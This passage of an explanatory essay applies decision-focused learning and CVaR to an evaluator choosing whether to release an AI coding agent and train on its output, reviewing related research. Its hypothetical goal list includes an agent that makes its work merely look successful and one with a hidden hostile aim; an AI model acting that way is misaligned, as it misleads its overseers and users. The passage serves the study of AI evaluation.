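A 1% chance of losing about 2,900 points is on the border, and so is a 0.2% chance of losing about 14,000. Her colleagues can disagree about both the probability and the size of the loss and still agree on the release. One may believe there is a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 points and another a 1% chance of losing 1,000, but both should favour broad release.

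The analysis also shows how much worse each option could do if the guess about *L* is wrong. Limited release can fall behind broad release by at most 28.5 points, however small *L* is. If *L* is 20,000, broad release falls behind by 71.5 points. That is a reason for caution when nobody can narrow down the loss, but someone still has to judge how seriously to take the conditions in which broad release fails. The analysis covers only the quantities she thinks to vary, so it won't reveal a goal missing from her list.

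### Judging options by their worst outcomes

A planner who worries about rare large losses can minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the decision loss instead of its average. If *R* is the decision loss, its CVaR at level α is:

CVaR(R) = min over η of {η + E[max(R − η, 0)] / (1 − α)}

With α = 0.9, this is the average decision loss over the worst tenth of cases. The best value of η is the loss at which the worst tenth begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

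*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* illustrates the measure with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the other day.

| Route | Loss on a normal day | Loss on a rare day | Average loss | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 3 | 30 |

Minimizing the worst tenth leads to Route A, which takes six minutes longer on average.

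The paper then replaces Route B with a route that normally takes 40 minutes but takes only 5 on the one day in ten when a tunnel is open. The rule now rejects Route A, because on those days it takes 25 minutes longer than the new route. The planner therefore takes a route that is slower both on average and at its worst, because decision loss counts a missed opportunity the same as a mishap. The paper defends the rule by arguing that planners who look only at bad outcomes can become too cautious and give up large gains. For a company worried about a catastrophe, though, the worst outcomes seem more relevant than the largest decision losses.

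To train a model this way, the method multiplies each case's contribution to the SPO+ gradient by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (loss/η − 1)))

Here the loss is the case's SPO+ loss, and η is the loss level at which the worst tenth of the current batch begins. A case exactly at that level gets a weight of one half. A larger β moves the weights of cases above that level closer to 1 and the weights of cases below it closer to 0.

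The experiments used 800 training cases and 1,000 test cases, repeated five times. In the harder version of the route problem, some roads usually cost a tenth of the normal amount but cost three times the normal amount in one case out of five. In the harder knapsack problem, some items were usually very valuable but occasionally almost worthless. The table gives the average decision loss over the worst tenth of test cases.

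| Problem | Plain prediction | SPO+ | SPO+ with tail weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, ordinary data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Routes, with extreme costs | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, ordinary data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knapsack, with extreme values | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

Ordinary SPO+ had about twice the tail loss of plain prediction on the harder data, and adding the weights cut SPO+'s tail loss by more than half. On routes, however, the weighted version's improvement over plain prediction was smaller than the variation between runs. The reported results cover only tail losses, so they don't show how much the weights raise the average loss.

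The evaluator could also use CVaR to choose among her three options. "Worst" would then refer to a share of her probability rather than a share of past cases.

| Cases she averages over | Broad release | Limited release | No release | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.1 | 36.6 | 92.6 | Broad release |
| Worst half | 36.2 | 41.6 | 100 | Broad release |
| Worst tenth | 181 | 48 | 100 | Limited release |
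| Worst 1% | 1,045 | 120 | 100 | No release |

If she looks at the worst tenth of cases, she chooses limited release whatever *L* is, so her guess no longer matters. She gives up 18.5 points on average for this protection. But she has to decide what share of cases to look at, and that choice can lead to any of the three options.

### A second decision about the same agent

Suppose the company later asks whether to train other models on the agent's output. If the agent has the intended goal, its code is good training material. Even a harmless quirk is a problem here, because it could spread to every model trained on the code. Not using the output scores 0 whatever the agent's goal is.

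| Goal hypothesis | Probability | Payoff of training on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 60.5% | 40 |
| Intended goal plus a harmless quirk | 30% | −50 |
| Making work look successful | 9% | −60 |
| Hidden hostile aim | 0.5% | −2,000 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **−6.2** |

Without further tests, the company should not use the output. The same three tests now have very different values:

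| Test | Detects | Value for the release | Value for the training decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless quirk | 0 | 8.8 |
| B | Hidden hostile aim | 10 | 3.8 |
| C | Making work look successful | 8.1 | 0 |

A negative result from Test A rules out the quirk and makes the output worth using, for an average gain of 0.605 × 40 − 0.09 × 60 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 8.8 points. After a negative result from Test C, the expected payoff from using the output is still slightly below zero, so the decision doesn't change.

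An evaluator who tested only for the release would have run B and C. If both were negative, there would be a 67% chance that the agent had the intended goal and a 33% chance that it had the quirk. Training on its output would then have an expected payoff of about 10 points, so the company might go ahead despite the risk of spreading the quirk. Test A would be worth almost 17 points at that stage. The evaluator could still run it if the company gave her time, but people might take the earlier results as a general clearance and never ask her to.

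Writing down which decision the tests were for makes this mistake less likely. Barrett and colleagues ask for a description of the decision, its context, and the reasons for framing it that way. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, and found that working through it changed the decision itself. They have not yet tested whether the method helps real decision-makers understand their decisions better.

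### Using a decision-focused model for a new problem

Models trained for one decision have the same weakness, which Lee and colleagues found when they tested a new journey between the other two corners of the grid. The figures are decision loss as a percentage of the lowest possible cost. A linear model fits the road costs well at degree 2 and badly at degree 8.

| Training method | Original journey, degree 2 | New journey, degree 2 | Original journey, degree 8 | New journey, degree 8 |
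|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 0.14 | 0.14 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 43.4 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 21.4 |

At degree 2, SPO+ gained almost nothing on the original journey, yet its loss on the new one was more than 60 times that of plain prediction. The geometry of the grid helps explain this. Suppose a model overestimates both roads into a junction by a minute and underestimates both roads out by a minute. On the original journey, every route through the junction uses one road in and one road out, so the errors cancel and SPO+ doesn't correct them. The new journey goes up the grid instead of down, so some routes through the junction look two minutes too long and others two minutes too short. PEAR restores a little of the error that doesn't affect the original decision, which may be why it did better.

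A smaller change can leave the advantage intact. In the knapsack problem at degree 8, SPO+ still had less than half the loss of plain prediction when the knapsack's capacity shrank from 50% to 30% of the items' total weight. When the capacity grew to 90%, plain prediction did slightly better than SPO+, and PEAR did better than both.

The planner's objective can change too. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, built simple models of how patients respond to treatment. Doctors may want to use such a model for patients with different priorities, such as shrinking a tumour or avoiding side effects. Several decision-focused models performed equally well on the original priorities, but their performance differed greatly on others because training did not favour any one of them.

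In tests using records from 5,939 intensive care stays, a model trained to make good decisions about blood pressure and kidney function did much worse when the priorities changed to oxygen and consciousness. A model trained for accuracy was less sensitive to the change, but it was not a safe alternative because its decisions were poor overall. A simple model can't describe everything about a patient, so one trained for accuracy may be mediocre for every purpose.

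When the data change, a planner can keep retraining. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who, in each round, predicts costs, makes a decision, sees the true costs and updates her model. The costs and the data can change every round. One of the paper's two methods refits the model to all past rounds with some random noise added, and the other adjusts it using the latest round.

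They compare the refitting method with the best single model for the whole period. After *T* rounds, the bound on its average extra loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), apart from an error term for imperfect optimization, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. For the method that uses the latest round, they allow the best model to change over time:

average extra loss ≲ √n × ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4) + optimization error

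Here *n* is the number of constraints and *P* is the total distance that the near-best models move. If they move by the same amount every round, *P* grows in proportion to *T* and the bound never shrinks. Both results also assume that near ties between decisions are uncommon.

In a simulation of 5,000 rounds, both methods chose lower-cost options than online versions of plain prediction and SPO+, although their predictions were less accurate. But the planner saw the true cost of every option after each round. The coding agent's evaluator never sees the agent's true goal, so she can't correct her model this way. She can update her beliefs from new evidence, but she has to notice for herself that the decision has changed.

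Some changes in the data don't affect the best decision. In Liu's example, the cost of a route rises sharply, but only in conditions where the planner was already avoiding it. A standard measure would show a large difference between the old and new data, but the best route would stay the same.

### Planning for foreseeable decisions

A company usually has some idea of what it will do with an agent after release, so the evaluator could aim her tests at several decisions at once. Sharma and colleagues tried a similar approach to choosing a model for several possible priorities. A doctor only has to give the ends of a range of priorities. They then chose the model with the best average result over that range, while requiring it to do nearly as well as before on the original priorities.

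In a cancer simulator, this method's treatments shrank tumours by about 35% for patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, compared with 20% for ordinary decision-focused training. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both methods achieved about 50%. Even without the requirement, the method kept 95% of the original performance. But these results cover only priorities within the chosen range. Mandi and colleagues describe a similar limit in Tang and Khalil's method, which trains one model for several known tasks but can't train it to generalize to new ones.

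For the coding agent, planning for both decisions changes which tests are worth running. Suppose the evaluator has time for two tests, and the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two decisions.

| Tests | Value for the release | Value for the training decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 18.8 | 28.8 |
| A and C | 8.1 | 14.2 | 22.3 |
| B and C | 18.1 | 9.2 | 27.3 |

She should now replace Test C with Test A, but only if the training decision is at least 84% likely to come up. Otherwise, B and C are still the better pair. She may also be able to put off Test A until the company asks about training, in which case she has little reason to run it early.

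If she has time for all three tests, the two decisions together give her a reason to identify the agent's exact goal. The release decision gives her a reason to distinguish the two harmful goals from each other and from the harmless ones, and the training decision gives her a reason to distinguish the intended goal from the quirk. She has a reason to distinguish any two goals that call for different options in at least one decision she foresees. The more decisions she foresees, the closer she comes to wanting general knowledge of the agent's goals.

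The list still doesn't justify learning everything about the agent. Whether it rewrites comments in verse or makes them too long may not change the right choice in any decision the evaluator can think of. The list also doesn't help with a decision that nobody foresees. The company can prepare for that with little effort by keeping the transcripts and a working copy of the agent, so that the evaluator can reexamine the old evidence and run the tests she left out.
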